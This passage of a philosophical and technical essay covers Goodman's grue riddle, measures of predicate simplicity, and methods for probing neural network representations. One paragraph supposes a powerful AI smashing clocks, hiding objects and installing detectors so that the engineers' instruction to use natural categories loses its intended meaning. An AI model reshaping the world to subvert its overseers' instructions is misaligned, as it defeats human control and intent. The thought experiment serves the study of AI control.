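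Quine (1969) looked for a basis for the habit in similarity. He argued that two green emeralds resemble each other more closely than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue. Green things therefore form a *kind*, and a predicate is projectible when it picks out exactly the members of some kind. He admitted that the general notion of similarity has a dubious scientific standing, but explained the success of our sense of similarity by evolution, since animals that grouped things in useful ways tended to survive. However, all of that selection happened before the date in the definition of grue, and an animal disposed to expect grue would have done exactly as well so far. Evolution therefore only adds more data from before the date, which doesn't favor green over grue.

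Others base the choice of predicates on the world rather than on our sense of similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans. David Lewis applied a similar idea to length. He held that some properties are perfectly natural, and that we should compare the simplicity of theories only in a language whose basic predicates name those properties. If he is right, the world determines the correct basis even if our data do not, so the premise about observations no longer matters. But it is hard to find out which properties are perfectly natural. Scorzato finds it hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best physics. If that is how we identify natural properties, we can't use naturalness to decide which theories to prefer. He also notes that one can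 build a silly theory entirely from natural kinds, with a crude general law and a long list of exceptions.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a test for whether a property is natural. As Hernández Conde describes it in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, objects are points in a space of qualities, with more similar objects closer together, and a natural property is a *convex* region, meaning that everything between any two of its points also belongs to it. Take a space with one axis for the wavelength of a stone's colour and another for the date of its first examination. A stone of 540 nanometres, examined a day before the cut-off, is green and early, so it is grue. A stone of 470 nanometres, examined three days after the cut-off, is blue and late, so it is also grue. The point halfway between them is a stone of 505 nanometres, examined one day after the cut-off,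 which is green and late and so not grue. The green region is therefore convex, but the grue region is not.

Whether a concept is convex depends on the choice of axes, so the problem of choosing basic predicates returns in another form. If we relabel the colour axis so that grue stones lie together on one side, grue becomes a single band and green splits in two. Gärdenfors can reply that the axes come from how people judge similarity, which experiments can study, but that makes naturalness relative to people. Scorzato objects that convexity is too strict for concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, where no obvious distance exists. He also finds it too lax, because a crude law with a list of exceptions can still use only convex properties.

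His own proposal keeps convexity but applies it only to measurements. A single direct measurement, he says, gives a central value with a convex region of error around it. No thermometer reading says that the room is at either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees. Every theory M must list the quantities that it takes to be directly measurable, and with what precision. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they agree logically and also make the same things measurable equally precisely. The complexity of M is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation:

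C(M) = minimum, over all M′ equivalent to M, of length(assumptions of M′).

This blocks Ξ = 0, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly and get a convex error region of the right size. It also separates green from grue, as the two-bit emeralds show. Suppose we know that a stone is green but have lost the record of when somebody first examined it. In terms of (g, t), the stone is either (1, 0) or (1, 1), which differ in one bit, but in terms of (r, t), it is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), which differ in both.

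An obvious objection is that an instrument that measured r without measuring t would leave the mirror image of that gap. Scorzato answers that we have much more freedom in choosing which words to treat as basic than in choosing what we can measure. One can build a grue meter from a colorimeter and a clock, but its errors near the date will have the split shape. A meter that measured grue directly, at normal precision, would need some new physical quantity, and any theory that used the meter would need extra symbols for that quantity.

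This answer is better than an appeal to habit because it relies on something outside language. Its weak point is the list of directly measurable quantities, which Scorzato lets each theory choose for itself within the limits of convexity. He concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. He also doesn't claim that shorter theories are more likely to be true. He judges the proposal by whether it matches the choices on which scientists broadly agree, so it may explain why we prefer to make predictions using "green" without showing that those predictions will be correct.

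### What serves as a network's basis

A neural network's inputs are its instruments, although it doesn't define its words. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, the second of which is t, with a weight that starts at zero. If we train it on early emeralds to output 1 for the green ones, the weight on t stays at zero. If the first input is g, the neuron learns to copy g and will output 1 for a late green emerald.

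Suppose the engineers had connected the first input to r instead. Training would be numerically identical, because r equals g on early stones. But a late green emerald has r = 0, so this neuron will output 0 for it, which means it has learned grue. Two speakers with different vocabularies could argue forever about the late stones, but anyone with access to the two neurons can inspect the difference in their wiring. So a network's basis can be a fact about the network that affects its outputs, even if engineers chose it.

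Models rarely receive predicates like "green" and "late" as inputs. An image classifier, for example, receives pixels. The pictures may contain some clue to the date, such as the background, but if they don't, the network cannot learn grue from them. Both rules are long when written in terms of pixels, and we can infer little about which is longer from the gap of three literals.

The complexity of grue also depends on the network's architecture. A neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute XOR, so a network of such neurons needs a hidden layer to compute grue. If the neuron instead takes the absolute value of the sum, one neuron is enough, because |g − t| equals g XOR t.

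The basic predicates could also be the features that a network has already learned. Suppose a trained network has a neuron for r in its last hidden layer and nothing that tracks g or t separately. A new output neuron on top of that layer can easily learn grue but cannot learn green, whatever the original inputs were. This is a bit like entrenchment, with the training history in place of a history of speech, and it fits the finding of Deora and colleagues that their transformers' preference for simpler hypotheses came from the simple tasks in their training. However, such a basis is hard to write down. Separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same kind of network, so two researchers could give one rule two different lengths.

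The right basis probably depends on the question. The encoding and the architecture are the right basis for predicting what a new network will learn, while a model's existing features seem better for predicting what it will learn from further training. A length is useful for either prediction only if its basis is stated.

A network's basis may also include predicates for which people have no words, a possibility the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network, such as a photograph that still looks like a panda to us but that the network labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural ones, which is evidence against many researchers' view that such errors come from memorized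 noise. When they removed the fragile features from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. So at least some of these features do predict the labels, although people cannot recognize them.

This complicates Quine's answer, which relies on the groupings that evolution made obvious to us. The features behind adversarial examples are not natural in that sense, but they project to new cases. Buckner does not conclude that science should adopt them, because they might be artifacts, like lens flares. A lens flare carries real information about where the light is, but its appearance depends on the camera. He suggests checking whether different methods find the same feature, and whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world. If such features belong to a network's basis, a rule that is one literal long for the network could take us pages to state,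 or we might be unable to state it at all.

A thought experiment from writing on AI control concerns the environment instead of the learner. It describes a planet with several green suns, always visible, and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up. The inhabitants call them grue, and can recognize some grue things by a hardness test, without knowing the time or the colour at that moment. On Earth we usually learn an object's colour and the time separately, and for that reason green strikes us as the more natural category. On that planet grue is natural as well. (What they call grue, we would call white.)

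If naturalness depends on what is easy to find out, someone can change it. A powerful AI could make it easy to learn that a thing is bleen and hard to learn that it is blue by hiding objects in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing bleen detectors everywhere. If engineers had told the AI to use natural categories, that instruction would no longer mean what they intended.

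## Nelson Goodman's measure of the simplicity of predicates

A rule's length depends on the basis in which it is written, so it would help to know whether some bases are simpler than others. Nelson Goodman worked on that question separately from the grue riddle. He developed a calculus that gives each basis a number, its *complexity-value*, which depends on the logical form of its undefined predicates, such as how many things each one relates and whether their order matters. Berka and Lee's (2011) bibliography of his writings lists seven articles from 1943 to 1959 with "simplicity" in the title. It also lists his book *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), which contains an early version of the calculus.

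Goodman gave his reasons in the first of these articles, *On the simplicity of ideas* (1944; the bibliography gives 1943, the date of the journal volume). We leave a predicate undefined only until we find a connection with the other predicates close enough to define it, so a system with fewer undefined predicates displays more of the connections in its subject. If such economy were trivial, we could leave every predicate undefined, but then we would have no system. According to the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he later applied the same idea to science, arguing that simplicity helps scientists choose between theories from the start and isn't just a matter of elegance to consider after they have found the truth.

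The number of undefined predicates is a poor measure of simplicity, because several predicates can be combined into one without making the subject any simpler. For example, two predicates of emeralds, "x is heavier than y" and "z was found before w", can be replaced by a single four-place predicate, "x is heavier than y, and z was found before w". We can then define "x is heavier than y" as meaning that the four-place predicate holds of x, y and some z and w. This definition fails if no emerald was found before any other, so Goodman assumes that every predicate applies to something.

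### The replaceability rule

Goodman's solution was to compare *kinds* of basis. "One two-place predicate" is a kind, and so is "one two-place predicate that is symmetric", meaning that if it holds of x and y in one order, it also holds in the other. The encyclopedia article quotes the rule from his 1958 paper *The Test of Simplicity*. If we can always replace a basis of kind A with some basis of kind B, then A is not more complex than B. Writing v for the complexity-value,

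if every basis of kind A is replaceable by one of kind B, then v(A) ≤ v(B).

To replace a basis, we explain new predicates in terms of the old ones and then define the old ones from the new. According to the article, bases of a given kind can "always" be replaced only if a routine procedure works for every one of them, not just an ingenious trick for one.

For example, we can replace the one-place predicate "x is green" with the two-place predicate "x is green and x is the same stone as y". We can then recover the original by defining x as green if the new predicate holds between x and itself. The same replacement works for any one-place predicate, so a one-place predicate is never more complex than a two-place one.

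There is no such recipe in the other direction. With only two stones, there are four possible one-place predicates, since each stone either has the property or doesn't. There are sixteen possible two-place predicates, since the stones form four ordered pairs, counting a stone paired with itself. A single recipe that starts from a one-place predicate can produce at most four of these sixteen.

### Two predicates worth 6 and one worth 5

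The rule only limits what the numbers can be, and Goodman's early method of calculating them had a problem with packing. In *An improvement in the theory of simplicity* (1950), he reported that the method generally gave a basis of two two-place predicates a value of 6. Packing them together gives a four-place predicate that he described as *self-complete* with respect to two of its places and also to the other two. In the emerald example, any pair of stones that can fill the first two places goes with any pair that can fill the last two. Goodman said that such a predicate has only one "joint" and therefore a value of 5.

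Both figures fit a count of one point for each place and one for each joint, if an ordinary two-place predicate has a joint between its places:

two two-place predicates: (2 + 1) + (2 + 1) = 6

one self-complete four-place predicate: 4 + 1 = 5.

So packing reduced the value by one without simplifying anything. Goodman's original rule allowed this, because it required a kind to have a higher value only when replacement always worked in one direction and not in the other. Here replacement works in both directions, since we can also unpack any four-place predicate of this sort into two two-place ones. The original rule therefore allowed any pair of values.

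Goodman proposed to strengthen the rule so that two kinds that are always replaceable by each other must have the same value "in the absence of contrary indications". The 1958 wording gives the same result, since v(A) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A) imply v(A) = v(B). If the value of a basis is the sum of the values of its predicates, as he later assumed, and each two-place predicate still has the value 3, then the packed predicate must have the value 6.

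A four-place predicate without this special structure should have a complexity above 6. With two stones there are 65,536 possible four-place predicates but only 256 pairs of two-place predicates, so no recipe could recover all the four-place predicates from such pairs. If an ordinary four-place predicate has a joint between each place and the next, its complexity is 4 + 3 = 7, which is above 6 as the rule requires.

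### How information lowers the value

The rule has a consequence that matters for anyone examining a predicate they don't fully understand. A symmetric two-place predicate is still a two-place predicate. Every basis of the symmetric kind is therefore already a basis of the general kind, and we can "replace" it with itself. It follows that

v(symmetric two-place predicate) ≤ v(two-place predicate).

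The same argument applies to any new fact that places a predicate in a narrower kind, not just to facts about symmetry. Such a fact can only lower the value or leave it the same. The value can rise only if somebody has to withdraw an earlier claim, for example because a relation they took to be symmetric turns out not to be.

Goodman's own postulates make symmetry lower the value. Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, quotes the relevant one from the 1955 paper *Axiomatic Measurement of Simplicity*. For otherwise comparable kinds K and L with the same number of places,

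v(K) − v(L) = sy(L) − sy(K),

where sy is a score for symmetry. Each extra point of symmetry takes one point off the complexity-value.

Facts about pairing a thing with itself also matter. In *New notes on simplicity* (1952), Goodman required that before calculating anything we replace each predicate with the simplest adequate set of *irreflexive* ones, which never hold of a thing paired with itself. (He credited some points in the paper to questions from two students, one of them "Mr. A.N. Chomsky".)

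Suppose a network takes two emeralds and outputs 1 or 0, and we treat its output as a two-place predicate P. If we know nothing more, we need two predicates to replace P. A one-place predicate Q is true of each emerald that gives 1 when paired with itself, and an irreflexive two-place predicate R is true of each pair of different emeralds that gives 1. Then P is true of x and y if R is true of them, or if they are the same emerald and Q is true of it. If we learn that every emerald gives 1 when paired with itself, we no longer need Q.

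| What we know about P | What replaces it | Value, counting places and joints |
|---|---|---|
| it has two places | a one-place and a two-place predicate | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| it also holds of every stone paired with itself | a two-place predicate | 3 |
| it is also symmetric | a symmetric two-place predicate | less than 3 |

If we learned instead that P never holds of two different stones, a single one-place predicate could replace it, with a value of 1.

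It isn't obvious what the falling number measures, since the network's output is the same in every row of the table. One could say that P had the lowest of these values all along and we were slow to find it, or that the value is a property of what we know about P and really does fall.

In a footnote to his first paper, in 1944, Goodman explained that by the complexity of a class (the collection of things that a predicate applies to), he usually meant the complexity of an idea of that class. Some classes count as "indeterminate" in his scheme because a certain number can't be determined from the idea, even though the class itself would have a definite number.

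By 1955 Goodman's postulates assigned values to what he called *relevant kinds*, which leaves it more open whether a predicate's value depends on what we know. A symmetric predicate belongs to the symmetric kind and also to the wider kind of all two-place predicates, so its value depends on which kind we use. We could use the narrowest relevant kind that the predicate in fact belongs to, or the narrowest one that our information puts it in. Only the second choice makes the value depend on what we know. The inequality holds either way, because it concerns kinds. On the first choice, it implies that an examiner who has missed some structure may have a figure that is too high, but not too low.

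### Green and grue tie

"Green" and "grue" are both one-place predicates, so the calculus gives them the same value. The bases {g, t} and {r, t} each contain two one-place predicates, so each basis has a value of 2 if each predicate has a value of 1. The same operation, an exclusive or with t, turns either basis into the other, so the strengthened rule would require the bases to have equal values even if the calculation didn't give that result.

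The two predicates would still have the same value if we knew more about them. The facts that lower a predicate's value are about how it applies to several things at once, such as whether it still holds when two of them are swapped. There are no such facts about a one-place predicate, because it applies to one thing at a time.

Comparing matching relations gives the same result. "x and y are the same colour" and "x and y are both grue or both not grue" are both symmetric, and both hold between every stone and itself.

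Goodman's measure of simplicity therefore can't justify a preference for green. He didn't expect it to, and relied on entrenchment for that. His calculus measures how much logical structure a basis uses, whereas formula length measures how much more we need to define a particular rule once we have the basis. Since {g, t} and {r, t} tie, we can't use the calculus to choose between them as the basis for measuring length.

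### Suppes's objections

The philosopher Patrick Suppes agreed with the general direction of Goodman's work but found much of the 1955 paper unsatisfactory. He thought that Goodman had confused the question of how simple a structure is with the question of which of several bases for the same structure is simplest.

Suppes began with predicates that depend on each other. Suppose one basis contains only "x is at least as heavy as y", and another contains both that predicate and "x is exactly as heavy as y", with a postulate that x and y are exactly as heavy as each other when each is at least as heavy as the other. The extra predicate adds nothing, since we could have defined it from the first. (Suppes stated the example abstractly, for any reflexive and transitive relation.) But Goodman's second postulate gives every predicate a positive value and adds the values up, so the larger basis has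 a higher complexity-value.

In the emerald example, adding r to {g, t} as a third undefined predicate, with the postulate r = g XOR t, raises the value from 2 to 3 although nothing has become more complex. We can detect this with Padoa's principle. A predicate is independent of the others if we can change what it applies to, keep the other predicates fixed, and still satisfy all the postulates. Here, fixing g and t also fixes r, so r is dependent. Suppes found it remarkable that Goodman's writings apparently never mention the principle.

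Goodman can answer that his rule compares kinds of basis. Two connected predicates of weight belong to the same kind as two unconnected ones, and no recipe will replace every unconnected pair with one predicate. On that reading, the higher value is consistent with the rule. But this answer works only because Goodman leaves connections between predicates out of his definition of a relevant kind, and Suppes thought this omission made the whole construction nearly useless. Almost every theory of interest has several connected predicates.

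His second example compares two theories that both contain a transitive relation, such as "x comes before y in the display case", and the relation "x is the same colour as y". The first theory does not connect the relations. The second includes a postulate that replacing stones with others of the same colour never affects which comes before which, so the order depends on colour alone. The second theory is more orderly, but Goodman's calculus gives both the same value.

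This is odd given how the calculus treats symmetry. The connected theory is a special case of the unconnected one, so the argument about narrower kinds applies to it too, and its value could be lower. Goodman lets a fact about one predicate lower the value, but not a fact about how two predicates are related.

Suppes also used a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to show how far apart the values of equivalent bases can be. Suppose that for any two things x and y the theory can define a third thing that stands for exactly that pair. Then a single two-place predicate can replace the whole basis, however many predicates it has. On the count above, a hundred two-place predicates have a value of 300, and the one that replaces them has a value of at most 4. We can make the gap as large as we like by adding more predicates to the original basis.

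This objection is weaker for a finite collection. Four emeralds make ten pairs, counting each stone paired with itself, and four stones can't stand for ten different pairs. Tarski's condition therefore fails for any finite set of two or more test cases. It can hold for theories about infinitely many things, which include most of the mathematics Suppes wanted to measure. He complained that Goodman never evaluated the standard theories of groups, rings or Boolean algebras, and instead focused on single predicates with many places, although interesting mathematical examples with five or more places are hard to find.

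The most damaging criticism may be that Goodman never defined "relevant kind". Suppes pointed out that it isn't a standard notion of logic, and that the axioms specify little about it except that relevant kinds are sets of bases. Readers have to work out from hints which properties count. Whether learning a fact lowers the value also depends on whether that fact is of a relevant sort, and there is no general test for that.

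Suppes also questioned how much the numbers mean. Goodman's fifth postulate sets the lowest value to 1 and makes the others the smallest whole numbers that fit. Suppes compared this to choosing between grams and pounds, which is convenient but adds no information about mass. Until someone works out how far the numbers can change without violating the other postulates, we don't know whether it means anything to call one basis twice as complex as another.

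Suppes ended with his own axioms for the relation "not more complex than", which compares bases. A basis consists of predicates and the axioms that govern them. In his account, adding predicates to a basis without changing its axioms never makes it simpler, and adding axioms without changing its predicates never makes it more complex. The second rule generalizes the principle about information, since axioms can describe connections between predicates as well as properties of a single predicate. Suppes left open whether a numerical measure exists for every relation that satisfies his axioms.

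### Kemeny's and Richmond's measures

John Kemeny's *Two measures of complexity* (1955) appeared in the same journal issue as Goodman's axioms. Suppes preferred Kemeny's measures because they don't use relevant kinds and because they give the same value to different bases for the same structure. Adding a predicate definable from the others doesn't change the value, and the display case sorted by colour counts as simpler than the unsorted one. But a measure that ignores the choice of basis can't rate {g, t} as simpler than {r, t}, because both describe the same structure.

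Forty years later, Richmond (1996), in *A simplification of the theory of simplicity*, found another anomaly in Goodman's calculus, which does not rank the different sorts of ordering relation. Richmond traced this to Goodman's special conditions on which possibilities count towards complexity, and dropped those conditions. As Scott (1996) summarizes the new measure in *Technical notes on a theory of simplicity*, a theory is simple if small subsets of its models (the situations the theory allows) show only a few different structures. Two structures count as the same if we can match up their members so that all the relations agree.

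The idea is easy to try on relations between two or three stones. A plain count of the possible structures (the full measure is more elaborate) gives the following:

| Relation between different stones | Structures on two stones | Structures on three stones |
|---|---|---|
| a ranking without ties | 1 | 1 |
| a ranking with ties allowed | 2 | 4 |
| a partial order, in which some stones may not be comparable | 2 | 5 |
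| any relation at all | 3 | 16 |

The ranking without ties is the simplest, because any three stones in it are arranged the same way, with one at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. This seems to explain why an orderly relation is simple better than counting places and joints does, and it doesn't need a list of approved properties. Scott reports that Richmond's measure ranks the ordering relations in an intuitively satisfactory way, but proposes a repair for some technical difficulties.

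Richmond's measure also takes into account all of a theory's hypotheses, including any that result from projecting a hypothesis to new cases. Even so, the plain count is the same for "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", because it doesn't depend on what the types of stone are called. The first hypothesis allows two types, green early stones and green late ones. The second also allows two, green early stones and blue late ones. Under either hypothesis, two stones can form three structures: both of one type, both of the other, or one of each.

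### Applying the calculus to a network's features

The encyclopedia article says that the calculus applies only to theories formal enough that we can identify their undefined predicates. Few scientific theories had reached that stage, and the article mentions applications only to systems that philosophers built by hand, such as Goodman's own. It is unclear whether anyone has calculated complexity-values for a trained network. Doing so would require several decisions that the network itself doesn't determine.

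We would have to decide which quantities to leave undefined, such as the inputs, the neurons, or the features in a dictionary. The calculus also needs predicates that are either true or false of a thing, whereas a feature has a numerical value. We could say that a feature is present when its value is above some threshold, but the choice of threshold affects which things the predicate applies to, and using one may discard information that later layers use.

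Suppose we make these choices for the image classifier that Fel and colleagues studied, and treat each photograph as one thing. Every feature is then a one-place predicate, true of some photographs and false of others. A feature for sky and a feature for insect legs each get a value of 1, and the dictionary of 10,000 features gets a value of 10,000, so the calculus only counts the features.

Suppes's objection about dependent predicates applies here, because the features outnumber the layer's neurons and a researcher calculates the features' values from the neurons' activations. The neurons are therefore the simpler basis by a count of predicates, although they are often harder to interpret. The calculus favors having few undefined predicates, whether or not people can understand them.

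Packing more information into each feature can also make a dictionary look smaller. For example, a single feature with 1,024 possible values can carry the same information as ten yes-or-no features. Goodman's strengthened rule doesn't count this as a gain in simplicity. It requires the same complexity value for both sets, because a routine procedure can convert either into the other. Anyone who compares dictionaries by size could use this convertibility test without accepting the rest of Goodman's calculus.

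The calculus can draw more distinctions if the network represents relations. In a language model, we could treat the positions of words in a text as the things the predicates apply to. Then "the word at x is the same as the word at y" is a symmetric two-place predicate, and "x comes immediately after y" is one that isn't symmetric, so the first would get the lower value. An experimenter could check whether networks learn symmetric relations sooner than otherwise similar relations that aren't symmetric.

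Even there, an examiner would need to show that the network's own relation is symmetric, not just the relation in the task description. With four inputs, this means checking six pairs in both orders. With a million inputs, it means checking almost five hundred billion pairs, unless the network's construction guarantees symmetry, as it would if the network added the two inputs together before doing anything else.

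## How easily a concept can be read out of a network

Goodman's calculus gives "green" and "grue" the same value, and counting literals favours one of them only after someone has chosen the basic predicates. Researchers can also compare concepts by probing each layer of a trained network. A concept counts as simple for that network if a weak probe can read it from an early layer. This measures the complexity of the readable variable, not of the rule or the mechanism.

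### Information that a limited reader can use

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the uncertainty about a variable Y is its entropy H(Y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The information that X carries about Y is how much learning X reduces that uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y|X). This definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph encrypted with a standard cipher. Encryption is reversible, so the encrypted photograph carries exactly as much Shannon information about its contents as the original. But without the key, training a network to find the grass in it would be much harder.

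Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restricted the reader instead. We first choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f gives probabilities for the values of Y, either after seeing x or without seeing anything (written ∅). If it gave probability p to the value that turned out to be true, it pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits, which is 0 for a correct certainty and 1 for even odds. Then

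H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) for any f in V

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is the *V-information*, the number of bits per case that the best reader in V saves by using X. Xu and colleagues require that any reader be able to ignore X, so the saving can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression on X explains.

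Processing X cannot increase its Shannon information about Y, but it can increase its V-information about Y. For example, decrypting a message increases the V-information for any reader who couldn't break the cipher. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Xu and colleagues argue that networks do the same when they turn pixels into features that let a simple classifier predict the label.

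V-information is also easier to estimate from samples than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. For a simple enough family V, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. However, the answer depends on V, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as relative to an observer.

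### Green and grue through a linear probe

Suppose the colour bit g and the time bit t are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. Green and grue then each apply to half of the stones, so each concept has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing g and t determines whether a stone is green and whether it is grue, so together they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about each concept.

A linear probe computes a sum s = a·g + b·t + c and converts it into a probability, which is one half when s = 0. To read green, the probe can put a very large weight on g and set c so that green stones get a large positive sum and blue ones a large negative sum. The penalty then falls towards 0, so the V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

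To read grue, the probe would need high sums for green early stones and blue late ones, and low sums for the other two types. But whatever the weights are,

s(green early) + s(blue late) = s(blue early) + s(green late),

because both sides equal a + b + 2c. Raising the sums for one pair therefore raises them for the other pair too. The penalty grows faster for confident mistakes than it falls for confident successes, so the probe does best by answering one half for every stone. That costs 1 bit per stone, so the V-information about grue is 1 − 1 = 0.

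The network described earlier has two hidden neurons, one for "green or late" and one for "green and late". Grue is the first neuron's output minus the second's, so a linear probe on these neurons can read it perfectly.

| Where the probe reads | Green, Shannon | Green, linear probe | Grue, Shannon | Grue, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the inputs g and t | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
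| the two hidden neurons | ½ bit | ½ bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The hidden layer makes grue readable but loses half of the information about green, because early green stones and late blue stones produce the same activations.

This doesn't avoid Goodman's symmetry. If the inputs included the grue bit r instead of the green bit g, a linear probe on them would get 1 bit about grue and none about green. But many other changes of basis no longer matter. Rotating or stretching the activations, or applying any other reversible linear operation to them, doesn't change a linear probe's V-information. Replacing g with g XOR t isn't linear, so it can change the V-information.

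How easily a concept can be read out of a network also depends on which cases we test. If all the stones are early, green and grue are the same variable, and a linear probe gets 1 bit about each. If one stone in ten is late, the best linear probe for grue ignores the date and gives each green stone a 90% chance of being grue. It then gets 0.53 bits, compared with 0 bits when half of the stones are late. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a version of the measure for single cases. By that measure, the probe gains 0.85 bits on each early stone and loses 2.32 bits on each late one.

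### Whether the probe does the work

A more powerful probe can read more concepts, but it may be doing the computation itself. A probe with two hidden neurons can learn to compute XOR, so it can "read" grue from the raw inputs, before the network has computed it. With a powerful enough probe and enough data, we would again be measuring only Shannon information about the concept.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe is memorizing labels. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the random labels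 are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

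The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it can also memorize almost any labelling, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their neurons during training, did not.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps them both to guess its part of speech and to memorize random labels.

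This explanation also exposes a weakness in the method, because it means that accuracy on random labels depends partly on the layer and not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a similar control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the paper had pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe.

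Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The representation does encode it in Shannon's sense, but the network may not have computed it. Suppose each emerald is described by g, t and thirty irrelevant bits. A probe with a few hidden neurons can learn to compute grue from these raw inputs but can't memorize random labels for millions of different stones, so it would be highly selective even though the network had computed nothing.

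*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) makes a newer argument with the same gap. It bounds the accuracy a probe could reach alone by the number of bits the probe's parameters can store. If the labels contain far more bits than that, and the model's own parameters carry no information about them, the probe's accuracy must approach chance. High accuracy would then show that the model contributes something. But the argument assumes that the labels can't be compressed, so it rules out a probe that memorizes them but not one that computes them from a simple rule. A million labels for grue, for example, follow from one short rule that a probe with nine parameters can store.

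Control tasks can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from two language models' step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

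### The number of bits needed to send the labels

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe does, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for n cases, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that predicts the labels well, each label takes only a fraction of a bit to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count.

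The *online code* conveys the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ C bits each, where C is the number of possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at cases t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i cases, the total length is

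L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns from few cases gives a short code.

For example, suppose Alice has 1,000 emeralds and a linear probe can learn green from the first ten. The code is about 10 bits long, since later labels add almost nothing to it. If a small nonlinear probe needs a hundred emeralds to learn grue from g and t, that code is about 100 bits long. With a linear probe, every grue label takes 1 bit, so the code is 1,000 bits long. The first two probes both end with perfect accuracy, and only the code length shows that the second needed more examples. V-information ignores this difference too, because it assumes that the best probe in the family has already been found. Marty and colleagues use a similar idea when they estimate a rule's complexity from how quickly a network learns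 it.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. In the table, layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

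On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took many more bits to encode. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for real labels in all ten. A second code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar lengths. It also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones.

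Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, a part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained weights, and still reached 95.7% when random matrices replaced those above layer 0. The code length, however, rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

However, code length and selectivity can rank layers differently. The code for parts of speech is shorter on layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were more selective on layer 2. The experiments used different probes, but code length and selectivity also measure different things. Selectivity falls when a layer makes words easy to identify, even if it makes their parts of speech equally easy to read. Code length seems the better guide to how complex a concept is for a network, because a concept's code length doesn't depend on how well a probe would do on another task.

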